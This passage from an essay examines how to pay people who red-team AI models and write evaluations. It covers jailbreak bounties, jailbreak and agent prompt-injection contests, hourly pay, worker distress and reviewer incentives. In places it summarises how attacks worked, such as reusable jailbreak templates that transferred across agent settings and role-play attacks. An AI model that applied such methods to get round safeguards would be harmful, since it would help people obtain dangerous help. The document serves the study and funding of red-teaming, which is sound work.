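| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per query, but the evidence that it is safer than the older version is limited. At the older version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. The difference between the production version and the two-stage version could very easily be due to chance.

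An unclaimed reward can be misleading. No participant in the bounty for the two-stage version found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports no universal jailbreak of the production version so far, but that version has had far fewer queries in testing than the two-stage version.

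The length of a bounty can also affect its result. Anthropic's public demonstration ran for seven days and drew about 3,700 hours of work. Four entrants cleared all eight questions, all in the last two days, so a five-day test would have had no winner. Anthropic counted 339 participants, which is also the number who passed the first question, so it may have left out people who never got past that question.

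### What contests pay for

In a contest, the organiser can rank whatever people achieve, so even a modest success can win something. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, describe how they ran the HackAPrompt contest with $37,500 in cash and other prizes. Because most of the ten challenges only required a model to print a harmless sentence, the organisers could check success automatically and publish the attacks. The score for each successful prompt was

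score = m × d × (100,000 − length).

Here d is the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10, and length is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the prompt. The multiplier m was 2 for ChatGPT, the hardest target in early tests, and 1 for the other two models. The organisers subtracted length to encourage short attacks, but doubling the score for ChatGPT could outweigh that penalty, and very long attacks on ChatGPT pushed up the leading scores. Even with the 10,000 used in the paper's worked example instead of 100,000, a 4,000-token attack on ChatGPT would beat the shortest possible attack on another model.

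The prize rules also seem to have influenced which models people attacked. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was the default, but entrants sent it only about 56,000 prompts, compared with 277,000 for ChatGPT and 228,000 for FlanT5-XXL, a weaker model. The organisers attribute this to the double score for ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for the best entry using FlanT5-XXL. The prize was not the only reason, since some entrants also found FlanT5-XXL easier to fool. Still, a small prize for a neglected target is a cheap way to try to improve coverage.

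Entrants solved nine of the challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth. It received relatively few attempts, probably because people saw no sign of progress and moved on. The organisers acknowledge that it may have no solution, although they and many contestants believed it was solvable but extremely difficult.

Gray Swan's contest of March and April 2025 was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes attacks on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated settings, such as one in which the agent is a medical clerk with access to patients' records. Gray Swan divided $171,800 among prizes for the first success against a target, for the number of successes, and for speed. A program judged each entry first, and experts at government AI institutes could hear appeals.

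A prize for the first success gives people a reason to try targets that nobody has beaten, while a prize for the most successes rewards people who reuse a method wherever it works. Speed prizes bring early results but favour people who can drop other work when a contest opens.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. A rival could take over the $200 by submitting a shorter attack, so people had a reason to keep working on challenges that others had already solved, but also to hold back their best attack until just before the deadline. The two highest scorers overall received $8,000 and $3,500.

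| Contest | Prizes | Entrants | Attempts | Successes | Prize money per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $37,500 | Over 2,800 | 602,000 | 78,000 | $0.48 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 | $4.63 |

The HackAPrompt figures combine practice attempts with entries for the leaderboard, so they may count some prompts twice. The targets also became harder, and the late 2025 contest required attackers to hide what they had done from the user. We therefore can't tell from the cost per success which organiser got better value. All three paid much less per success than a bounty does, though many of those successes were variations on the same method.

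### How varied the winning attacks are

Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques, some from earlier research and some new. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in the late 2025 contest into 27 strategies, and the average attempt used about four. Successful attacks far outnumbered both the techniques and the strategies.

A contestant can often use one good method on many targets. In the spring 2025 contest, a single template with only the task changed worked in 58 percent of the settings tested on one model. If all 44 settings were tested on that model, the template could produce about 25 successes. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of attacks on the same model in the same setting, so a slightly reworded copy still counted as a new success.

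A few people contributed many of the reusable attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several settings. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 settings and on nine models. Four of the groups each came from a different person, and the fifth came from nine people. Valen Tagliabue, one of HackAPrompt's winners, was also the first person to clear all eight questions in Anthropic's demonstration. A contest may therefore be most useful for finding a few exceptional red teamers, whom a developer can later hire.

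A prize for the number of successes also encourages people to attack the weakest models. In the late 2025 contest, about one in 12 attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about one in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan hid the models' names, but contestants could see which models their attacks worked on, and they made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5.

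The attacks that beat the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, revealed the most about weaknesses that models share. When Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 of these attacks on the other models, they worked 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An organiser who wants to find shared weaknesses should therefore pay more for attacks that beat robust models, and pay only once for each method.

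Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. A longer contest would probably have produced more successes, but not necessarily more methods.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest, which offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan planned to release new settings each week until 2 November. New settings limit how long a contestant can profit from one method. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest as a three-week bug bounty on production agent software. Testing production software should make the results more relevant to real products than results from simulated settings.

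The tests now require more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do them. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. To bring in newcomers, Gray Swan has added practice challenges, certificates and a path to professional testing work. It also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

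### Narrow scope, high thresholds and small payouts

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, argues that the developers' programmes are too narrow. OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks from its safety bounty, and it limited its biology bounty of April 2026 to one model in one product for about three months. Google also excludes jailbreaks, but pays up to $20,000 for faults such as an agent that takes harmful actions or leaks private data. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven developers and found that Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws, while DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty.

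OpenAI, as quoted in the post, excludes jailbreaks because forbidden content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". The company also doesn't want to pay for rude language or for information anyone can find with a search engine. These are fair reasons to refuse most single jailbreaks, but they are less convincing when a jailbreak gives real help with a weapon, because the developer needs to know about it even if no quick repair exists. OpenAI accepts this to some extent, since it pays for such jailbreaks in its private biology programme.

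The post also objects to the 50 percent rule and suggests that a single success might be enough because a terrorist group would need only one. This is a good argument for a lower threshold. But a reward for any single success would encourage people to repeat weak prompts until one happened to work, and AI tools have already made doubtful reports very easy to produce.

Open entry would bring in more people, and the post suggests that language models could grade their reports. In Anthropic's demonstration, mistakes by the automatic grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26 percent of submissions. That figure covers only cases where the grader refused to grade, and leaves out answers that earned points they didn't deserve, as happened in the first bounty.

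According to the post, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports since July 2025, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. But OpenAI's announcement gives the launch date as 25 March 2026. The post probably dates from between late April and early July 2026, because it describes that April's biology bounty as still open at $25,000. The six rewards would then cover between one and three and a half months of the public programme, rather than the nine months to a year implied by a July 2025 start. The earlier date may refer to a private phase, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one for this programme.

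The number of rewards and the $250 average come only from the post. Even if they are right, they don't show that OpenAI underpays, because the reports may have described minor faults. According to the post, OpenAI's systems were most likely already fairly robust, but it is also possible that few people knew about the bounty or that OpenAI was reluctant to pay. OpenAI could help outsiders judge by publishing the number of reports it receives, the share it accepts, and examples of accepted and rejected reports.

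The advertised rewards for universal jailbreaks are large, but participants run a high risk of earning nothing. The one attack that got answers to all eight questions despite Anthropic's first replacement safeguards took 100 hours to find. For that much work, a specialist who charges $100 an hour would need a 40 percent chance of success to break even on a $25,000 reward, and still a 20 percent chance at OpenAI's new rate of $50,000.

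## Salaries and hourly pay

A developer can take on the risk of failed searches itself by paying red teamers for their time, whether or not they find anything.

Failed searches are also useful to the employer. Suppose two staff red teamers work full-time for 12 weeks, or 960 hours in all, and find no universal jailbreak. The calculation used for unclaimed bounties then implies that people of similar skill are unlikely to find one more often than about once in 320 hours. The employer can also ask the two to log every method they tried, which a bounty hunter who has given up has no reason to do.

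Paying for time also gets dull work done. A salaried writer loses no pay by taking on a subject in which questions are slow to write, or by spending an afternoon confirming an answer. This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom favour a fixed wage when the buyer can't measure an essential part of the job.

Some work also requires access that a company would not give a stranger, such as to an unreleased model. Other work requires training that is only worth its cost if people stay. Suppose a writer paid $100 an hour needs ten hours to learn the specification. The training adds $50 to the cost of each hour of writing if the writer then works for 20 hours, but only $5 if they work for 200.

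The drawback of hourly pay is that a writer earns as much on a slow day as on a good one. In the opening example, writer A produced two usable questions a day. At $50 an hour for eight hours, each question costs $200, half the price under the rule that paid $400 per checked model failure. If A slows to one usable question a day, each costs $400 under either rule. The buyer therefore still needs to check samples of the work, even though the pay doesn't depend on the result.

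### What people produced when paid by the hour or by the task

In an early red-teaming project, Anthropic paid some crowd workers per task and others by the hour (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The 324 workers tried to make a chatbot say harmful things. The 307 from Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The other 17, from the freelance marketplace Upwork, earned $20 an hour.

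About 50 people produced roughly 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The remaining workers averaged fewer than 30. The effective number of contributors, calculated like the effective number of subjects in a test, was at most about 77.

Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting word that began with a given letter and was aimed at a given group, then changing the letter and the group. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to payment per task, which rewards speed. Paying the workers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, but engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. A buyer with similar costs saves little by choosing the pay rule that yields the cheapest attacks.

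None of the attacks in the collection tested the models' ability to write code, although the models had learned from some code in training. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that the crowd did not, including some that asked the model to play a malicious character. This suggests that people who know a system well can find attacks that a large crowd misses. But the staff tested the models informally, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable.

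*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), another Anthropic paper, has a closer comparison. About 30 regular workers talked to models and chose the better of two replies. Roughly half came from Upwork and earned an hourly rate, while the rest came from Mechanical Turk and earned a fee per task. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of a week's data. According to the paper, they chose to do more work, and the fee per task encouraged quicker conversations.

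Anthropic did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the amount of data doesn't show how useful it was. A buyer who needs many short conversations might prefer the faster group, but one who needs careful test questions has less reason to do so.

Ganguli and colleagues paid reviewers at least $20 an hour to judge the attacks, because content safety specialists had advised them to pay for time and avoid quotas. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 attacks and often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. On Fleiss's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement among the reviewers and the red teamers, who had rated their own attacks, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 on a yes-or-no rating. Among the three reviewers alone, it reached 0.55 at best. Hourly pay gave the reviewers time to think, but Anthropic had not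 defined "harmful", so careful people could still reach different verdicts. A bonus for each successful attack would therefore have led to many disputes.

None of these studies randomly assigned similar people to a salary or a fee per item for the same evaluation work, so they can't show which form of pay produces more correct or more varied material. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath don't show this either, because both benchmarks' question writers competed for prizes or earned fees per question, in some cases probably on top of a monthly retainer.

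*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* changed its payment rule partway through the project. A buyer who does the same can compare error rates before and after the change, which is a cheap way to get some evidence about the effect of the new rule.

### Pressure from managers and shared habits

People who depend on a company for next month's pay may hesitate to report that its product is unsafe. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later. Another said that managers furiously ordered his team to stop after it broke into a weather-prediction system.

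Both men worked for outsourcing firms, so hiring outsiders doesn't remove the pressure. A firm that wants another contract has much the same reason to please the client as an employee who wants to keep a job. The pressure was also greater because most companies began red teaming only after they had built the product, when a serious finding could delay its release.

Some teams did resist. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually said the early results fell short of Apple's requirements for its app store. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. An employer can make resistance easier by having the red team report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch and promising the same pay whatever the team finds.

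Salaried teams can develop shared habits that are hard to notice. One researcher said in an interview that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults related to that training and become less creative. At a social media company, four people each monitored a list of keywords and rarely discussed anything beyond those lists. A team with such habits may cover everything in its written specification and still miss faults that nobody thought to include.

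Ren and colleagues spoke to too few people to show how common these problems are. But the same weakness may explain why some software bounties brought in different kinds of flaws than internal teams found. An employer can limit this weakness by regularly bringing in outsiders and letting them choose some of their targets before they see the staff's list.

### Staff, visiting experts and data companies

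A buyer can employ a permanent team, hire outside experts for a few days, or pay by the hour through a data company, which recruits people to write and grade material for AI developers.

| Arrangement | Best suited to | Main weakness | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff team | Confidential systems, long investigations and keeping a test up to date | Shared habits and dependence on the employer | Regular outside tests and a manager outside the product team |
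| Outside experts on day rates | Rare knowledge, or a second opinion on a serious finding | Little time to learn the system, and a wish to be hired again | Paid preparation and a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict |
| Experts hired by the hour through a data company | Many fields at short notice | High turnover and little contact with the buyer | Guaranteed hours and direct answers to writers' questions |

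Hourly rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives advertised rates for specialists, based on Bloomberg's reporting. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) covers two lower-paid projects run by Mercor. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a former content marketer who answered an advertisement for copywriting and ended up working for Mercor.

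| Work | Hourly rate | Cost of an eight-hour day | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Civil rights law | $400 | $3,200 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | $1,360 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | Up to $960 | PYMNTS |
| Copywriting | From $45 | From $360 | 科技迷M |
| Mercor's Musen project | $21 | $168 | Ngo |
| Mercor's Nova project | $16 | $128 | Ngo |

The daily costs are only a rough guide to what a visiting expert would charge. Someone who gives up two days of clinic or court work may want more per day than eight times an hourly rate advertised for flexible work at home. A few people earn much more than the rates in the table, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

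Rates also differ between data companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These categories are broad, so the two companies may be advertising quite different work. Still, a buyer should ask how much a company will pay the writers, because a company that charges a high price may not pay enough to attract good experts.

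Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80 percent of them in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). They have no set hours, and some work 10 hours a week while others work 40 or more. This flexibility suits a doctor with a free evening, and it also lets the company stop a project at short notice.

### Pay cuts, unpaid time and cancelled projects

Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Musen, a Mercor project for Meta, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. In November 2025 Mercor told contractors that it was ending Musen because the project's scope had changed, then offered them work on Nova at $16 an hour, down from $21. According to Futurism, managers had recently told contractors that Musen would last until the end of the year.

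According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor called the reported information "inaccurate" without saying which details were wrong, and stressed that its work is temporary and organised by project. Musen's contractors labelled data and did not necessarily write expert tests, but better-paid writers face the same uncertainty.

The former content marketer described by 科技迷M joined several hundred people who wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed grading standards. Each task took hours. The managers did not say which AI developer was the client. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. She accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake.

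Other workers didn't know when tasks would arrive or run out. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes one who wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not". People who work through the night because the tasks may be gone by morning are likely to make more mistakes, which also hurts the buyer. A buyer can reduce these problems by guaranteeing each writer a minimum number of hours and paying for a week's notice. At $100 an hour and 20 hours a week, the notice costs $2,000 per writer.

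Applicants also spend time before they earn anything. According to Contrary Research, Mercor's candidates do a 20-minute video interview with an AI, and some roles also require written exercises. If Mercor doesn't pay for that time, the interview costs a physicist who could charge $170 an hour about $57. Mercor reduces the burden by reusing a candidate's results for similar roles. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems of US data workers. A buyer who needs a long writing test can pay applicants to take it, which may attract busy people who would otherwise not apply.

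Hourly contractors can also put too little effort into their work. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that Mercor requires them to install time-tracking software and has caught some using AI to criticise an AI's answers. The software can show that someone was at the computer, but a reviewer has to read the work to judge whether they thought about it.

### How the hourly rate affects who takes part

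A lower rate can change a study's results even if participants work just as carefully. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had this problem when it repeated a study of programmers. The programmers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The first study paid $150 an hour, and the second, which began in August 2025, paid $50.

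METR collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks in the second study. But more people than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The hourly rate can determine whether this programmer submits the task. A submitted task is equally likely to take 2 hours or 20, so it takes 11 hours on average, nine more than if the programmer held it back. At $50 an hour, the study pays an average of $550, or $61 for each extra hour. At $150 an hour, it pays $183 for each extra hour. A programmer who values an hour at $100 would submit the task at the old rate of $150 and hold it back at the new rate of $50.

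METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing people and tasks, and that lower pay probably contributed. Both changed between the two studies, so METR can't say how much each mattered. In the second study, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 percent for programmers returning from the first study and 4 percent for new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but METR believes the true gains were probably larger, because the tasks that would have gained most were missing.

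A low hourly rate for writing questions or attempting a test may also exclude the busiest specialists, and those who remain may choose the easiest assignments. To measure the effect of pay, a buyer could randomly offer each invited expert one of two rates and compare who accepts. Assigning the tasks would prevent experts from holding some back. METR is considering fixed tasks for this reason, as well as shorter studies with higher pay.

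METR also found that AI agents make hours harder to count, because programmers often did something else while an agent worked. An hourly contract should therefore state whether it covers time spent waiting for an agent.

### Rest and support for people who work with harmful content

Red teamers sometimes have to play an extremist or an abuser for hours to see whether a model will help them. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that playing such a role can cause a different kind of distress from seeing harmful material. They cite reports of red teamers experiencing guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

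Even a short session can be upsetting. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities to make chatbots repeat prejudices about people like them. They measured participants' mood before and after a 45-minute session. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and participants thought less well of their group's standing, although their own self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended further support for five of the 20 because of their reactions.

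Yet 14 participants said the session was too short and were disappointed to stop. Wanting to continue is therefore not a reliable sign that someone is coping well. The study had no comparison group doing another demanding task, and it did not measure how long the distress lasted. The researchers also excluded seven applicants who seemed at higher risk, so an unscreened group might react more strongly.

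Most of the evidence on longer exposure to disturbing material comes from content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and followed a smaller group in the United States. About 26 percent scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, and 42 to 49 percent scored above the threshold for depression. Moderators who thought their workplace cared less about well-being tended to have more severe depression. These rates may not apply to red teamers, many of whom work only with text and can choose their topics.

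Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 reported little distress, with an average rating of 0.31 for feeling upset on a scale from 0 to 4. They could preview and skip conversations, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. But this average comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work upsetting may have stopped before answering.

People paid by results lose money when they take a break, so those who most need to stop have a reason to carry on. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, which included training, a rest and an interview, and promised the full amount to anyone who stopped early. If participants had instead earned the $38 only from successful attacks during the 45 minutes of red teaming, a ten-minute break would have cost them about $8.

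Under hourly pay, the employer can pay for breaks and for time spent talking the work over with colleagues. If a red teamer earns $50 an hour and spends one hour of an eight-hour day this way, the employer still pays $400, or about $57 for each of the other seven hours. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure. A salaried red teamer who reaches the limit can spend the rest of the day writing reports or checking fixes, whereas a bounty hunter would have to stop earning.

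*Safe RLHF* (2023), a project on training safer models, used crowd workers who had eight-hour weekdays, weekends off and regular meetings to reduce stress. They earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about twice the local average or more.

But a regular wage doesn't guarantee support. Most companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological help. At one company, managers gradually gave the work on AI-generated pornography to women, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit. An employer should instead let people refuse a topic without losing pay, and rotate the most disturbing work among those who agree to do it.

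Contractors often have no health insurance through their work, so Pendse and colleagues suggest an organisation for red teamers, similar to an actors' union, that could arrange cover across many short jobs. They also recommend varied assignments, time to step out of a role after a session, and support from people who know the work. In a study of moderators that they cite, people who talked to colleagues, or who had mental health services available, tended to be less distressed. Using the services was not linked to lower distress, perhaps because the most distressed people were the most likely to use them.

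Confidentiality agreements can hinder such conversations. A contract can require red teamers to keep a working attack secret while explicitly allowing them to discuss how the work affects them with colleagues, a doctor or a counsellor. Pendse and colleagues also want counsellors to be clearly separate from the employer, because moderators in earlier studies feared that what they said would reach their managers.

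## Paying for checking

A careless review can look just like a careful one, so a buyer has much the same problem with reviewers as with writers. Checking therefore needs its own budget and payment rule.

### What reviewers gain by approving or objecting

Suppose a careful review takes an hour, because the reviewer has to solve the problem, and a skim takes five minutes. At $100 per review, a careful reviewer earns $100 an hour and a skimmer earns $1,200. The skimmer will probably approve nearly everything, since only objections need an explanation.

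Paying only for errors creates the opposite temptation, to raise far-fetched objections. If each item takes an hour to review, 10 items in 100 are faulty, and a careful reviewer catches 70 percent of the faults, that reviewer finds 7 errors in 100 hours. The buyer would have to pay about $1,430 per error for the reviewer to earn $100 an hour. At that price, a reviewer who raises far-fetched objections that succeed one time in five earns an average of $286 per objection, perhaps for a few minutes' work. Careful reviewers also earn less as the writers improve. With only 2 faulty items in 100, they would need over $7,000 per error to earn the same hourly rate.

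Hourly pay gives the reviewer no reason to prefer either verdict, but it doesn't stop anyone from skimming for five minutes and billing for an hour. The buyer can make this harder by asking for the reviewer's own worked answer with every verdict. The buyer can also plant items it knows are faulty. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of faults has only a 0.2 percent chance of missing five in a row, so someone who misses all five almost certainly isn't checking. The buyer needs to plant sound items too, or a reviewer who rejects everything will pass.

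Planted items are better for deciding whom to rehire than for setting pay. Suppose one item in ten is planted and half of those are faulty. Someone who approves everything gets 50 percent of the planted items right, while a careful reviewer who catches 70 percent of faulty items and wrongly rejects 15 percent of sound ones gets 77.5 percent right. The bonus for each correct verdict on a planted item would have to be about $3,600 to pay for an extra hour of work on every item.

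### Feedback and selection by experts

Reviews can also improve later questions if writers hear the results. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk writers to four groups, all of which wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. The basic rate was $3.50 for two questions, an estimated 12 to 15 minutes of work.

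The baseline group only wrote questions. The explanation group earned $4 for two questions and also had to explain what reasoning each question required and what made it hard. The other two groups went through a tutorial and three small trial rounds. After each round, writers received feedback and only the top 80 percent could continue, with bonuses of $5, $7 and $10 for those who did. Experts judged the work throughout in one of these groups, while in the other the best-rated crowd workers took over the judging after the first trial round. One in five of the 150 writers who finished the tutorial reached the final round.

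Nangia and colleagues compared the results using the human-model gap, which is people's accuracy minus a model's. The table gives the gap for two models on the questions where the writer and four checkers all chose the same answer.

| Group | Questions collected | Cost per question | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 1,558 | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
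| Written explanations | 1,534 | $2.00 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback from crowd judges | 1,600 | $5.00 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Feedback from experts | 1,580 | $3.76 | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Crowd judges cost more and gave no consistent benefit, probably because their ratings were unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Fleiss's kappa, was 0.65 for the experts and 0.33 for the crowd judges. In the crowd-judged group, difficulty rose most after the first trial round, the only round that experts had judged.

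Paying writers extra for explanations failed because they earned the money whatever they wrote. Of 100 sampled explanations, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, such as a remark that the question needed "good and deep knowledge". Nangia and colleagues leave open whether explanations would help if a buyer screened out people who submit such remarks.

The trial does not separate the effect of training writers from the effect of keeping only the best ones. Harder questions also caused more disputes. The writer and the four checkers agreed on about 58 percent of the questions from the expert-trained group, compared with 71 percent from the baseline group, so a buyer who trains writers this way still has to check their answers.

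Including the experts' time, the cost was $4.23 per question, of which about $2.48 went to training. That comes to roughly $3,900 in all. If the same writers produced ten times as many questions, training would cost about 25 cents per question. This method therefore suits a buyer who plans to keep the writers for a long project.

### Experts who look for shortcuts

Experts can also review the whole collection as it grows and change what the buyer pays for. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, gave 99 crowd workers short texts and had them write sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect given the text. If the text is "Jenny loves all animals", then "Jenny loves cats" is definitely correct. Workers often put a word such as "not" in the incorrect sentences, so a model could predict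 the label from the sentence alone.

Three groups of workers each wrote about 3,500 examples a week for five weeks. In two groups, linguists reviewed each week's work, banned words that gave away the label, and offered $0.05 to $0.10 per example for writing in less predictable ways. One of these groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

By the end, a model scored about 5 points lower on the checked examples from the linguists' groups than on those from the baseline group, and it guessed fewer labels correctly when it wasn't shown the text. Training on the new examples did not improve its results on outside datasets. The linguists' work raised the cost per example by 31 percent, from a base of about $0.38. Adding the chatroom brought the increase to 58 percent and had no measurable benefit.

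Workers attempted only 29 percent of the optional challenges in one group and 21 percent in the other. More than half said they would have done more for higher pay. Parrish and colleagues recommend a bonus of at least 15 percent of the basic rate.

They also paid $5 a week to anyone who completed more than 25 tasks and had at least 95 percent of their checked examples confirmed. But checkers saw only one example in seven, too few for a cut-off to reward care much more than luck. If the checked examples were chosen at random, someone who completed 26 tasks, or 78 examples, would have about 11 checked and would lose the bonus if a checker objected to even one. A worker with the baseline group's average confirmation rate of 93.7 percent would get the bonus about half the time, and one with a rate of 98 percent would still miss it about one time in five.

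### How much of the fee to hold back

A held-back fee gives the writer something to lose on each item. To see how large it must be, let

- h be the fee held back,
- q the chance that the buyer checks the item,
- d the chance that a check catches a bad item,
- f the chance that a check wrongly rejects a sound one, and
- c the extra cost to the writer of sound work.

The buyer pays h unless a check rejects the item. A writer who does sound work therefore gains h(1 − qf) − c on average from this part of the fee, and one who submits a bad item gains h(1 − qd). Sound work pays if

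q · h · (d − f) ≥ c.

Suppose sound work takes 72 more minutes of a writer's time at $100 an hour, so that c is $120.

| Share of items checked (q) | Bad items caught (d) | Sound items rejected (f) | Smallest held-back fee (h) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 70% | 15% | $218 |
| 50% | 70% | 15% | $436 |
| 20% | 70% | 15% | $1,091 |
| 100% | 40% | 15% | $480 |
| 100% | 70% | 5% | $185 |

Checking half as many items doubles the amount the buyer must hold back. Less accurate checking also raises that amount, and if reviewers reject sound items as often as bad ones, no held-back fee will work. The writer also must not know in advance which items the buyer will check.

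Wrong rejections cost a careful writer qfh on average, which is about $33 per item whether the buyer checks every item and holds back $218 or checks half and holds back $436. The buyer has to add at least that much to the fee, or careful writers will go elsewhere. Checking half the items is riskier for the writer, who has a 7.5 percent chance of losing $436 instead of a 15 percent chance of losing $218.

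The formula assumes that the extra work always turns a bad item into a sound one. In practice it may only reduce the chance of a fault, say from 30 percent to 5 percent. The writer then gains only a quarter as much from being careful, so h has to be four times as large. With every item checked, that makes h $873, which is more than many buyers pay for an entire item.

A buyer can instead lower c by paying separately for extra work that a reviewer can see, such as a second derivation or a list of sources. If such payments cover $90 of the $120, a held-back fee of $218 is enough even in this harder case.

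The buyer also saves h with every rejection, which gives writers a reason to distrust the verdicts. Promising to spend forfeited fees on later checks would reduce their distrust.

### Letting the writer reply

Even a fairly good review rejects many sound items when most items are sound. If 10 of 100 items are faulty, reviewers with the rates in the first row of the table correctly reject 7 items and wrongly reject 13 or 14, so about two-thirds of the rejections are mistakes.

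Letting writers reply to reviewers can keep some of those items from being lost, as it did in an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, but a persuasive writer may also talk a reviewer out of a valid objection.

Replies are worthwhile when they increase d − f, the share of faults caught minus the rate of wrong rejections, because the held-back fee h depends on that difference. If replies reduce wrong rejections from 15 to 5 percent and the share of faults caught from 70 to 65 percent, the difference grows from 55 to 60 points, and the held-back fee can fall from $218 to $200. If the share of faults caught fell to 55 percent instead, the difference would shrink to 50 points, and writers would have less reason to be careful than they had without replies.

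A writer with $218 at stake will contest almost any rejection, so the buyer should budget for disputes. If each one takes an hour and costs $100, settling about 20 adds roughly $2,000 to the cost of 100 items. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide, since most people are reluctant to overrule themselves. One written reply is usually enough for the writer to point out an overlooked source or a misread definition.

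### Solving the item without the answer key

A reviewer can avoid being led by the writer's reasoning by solving the item first. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, checkers answered each question themselves and could mark it as invalid. To qualify, they had to get at least three of five sample questions right. Experts had already answered one in ten of the questions. The researchers paid bonuses for getting these right and removed seven checkers who got more than half of them wrong.

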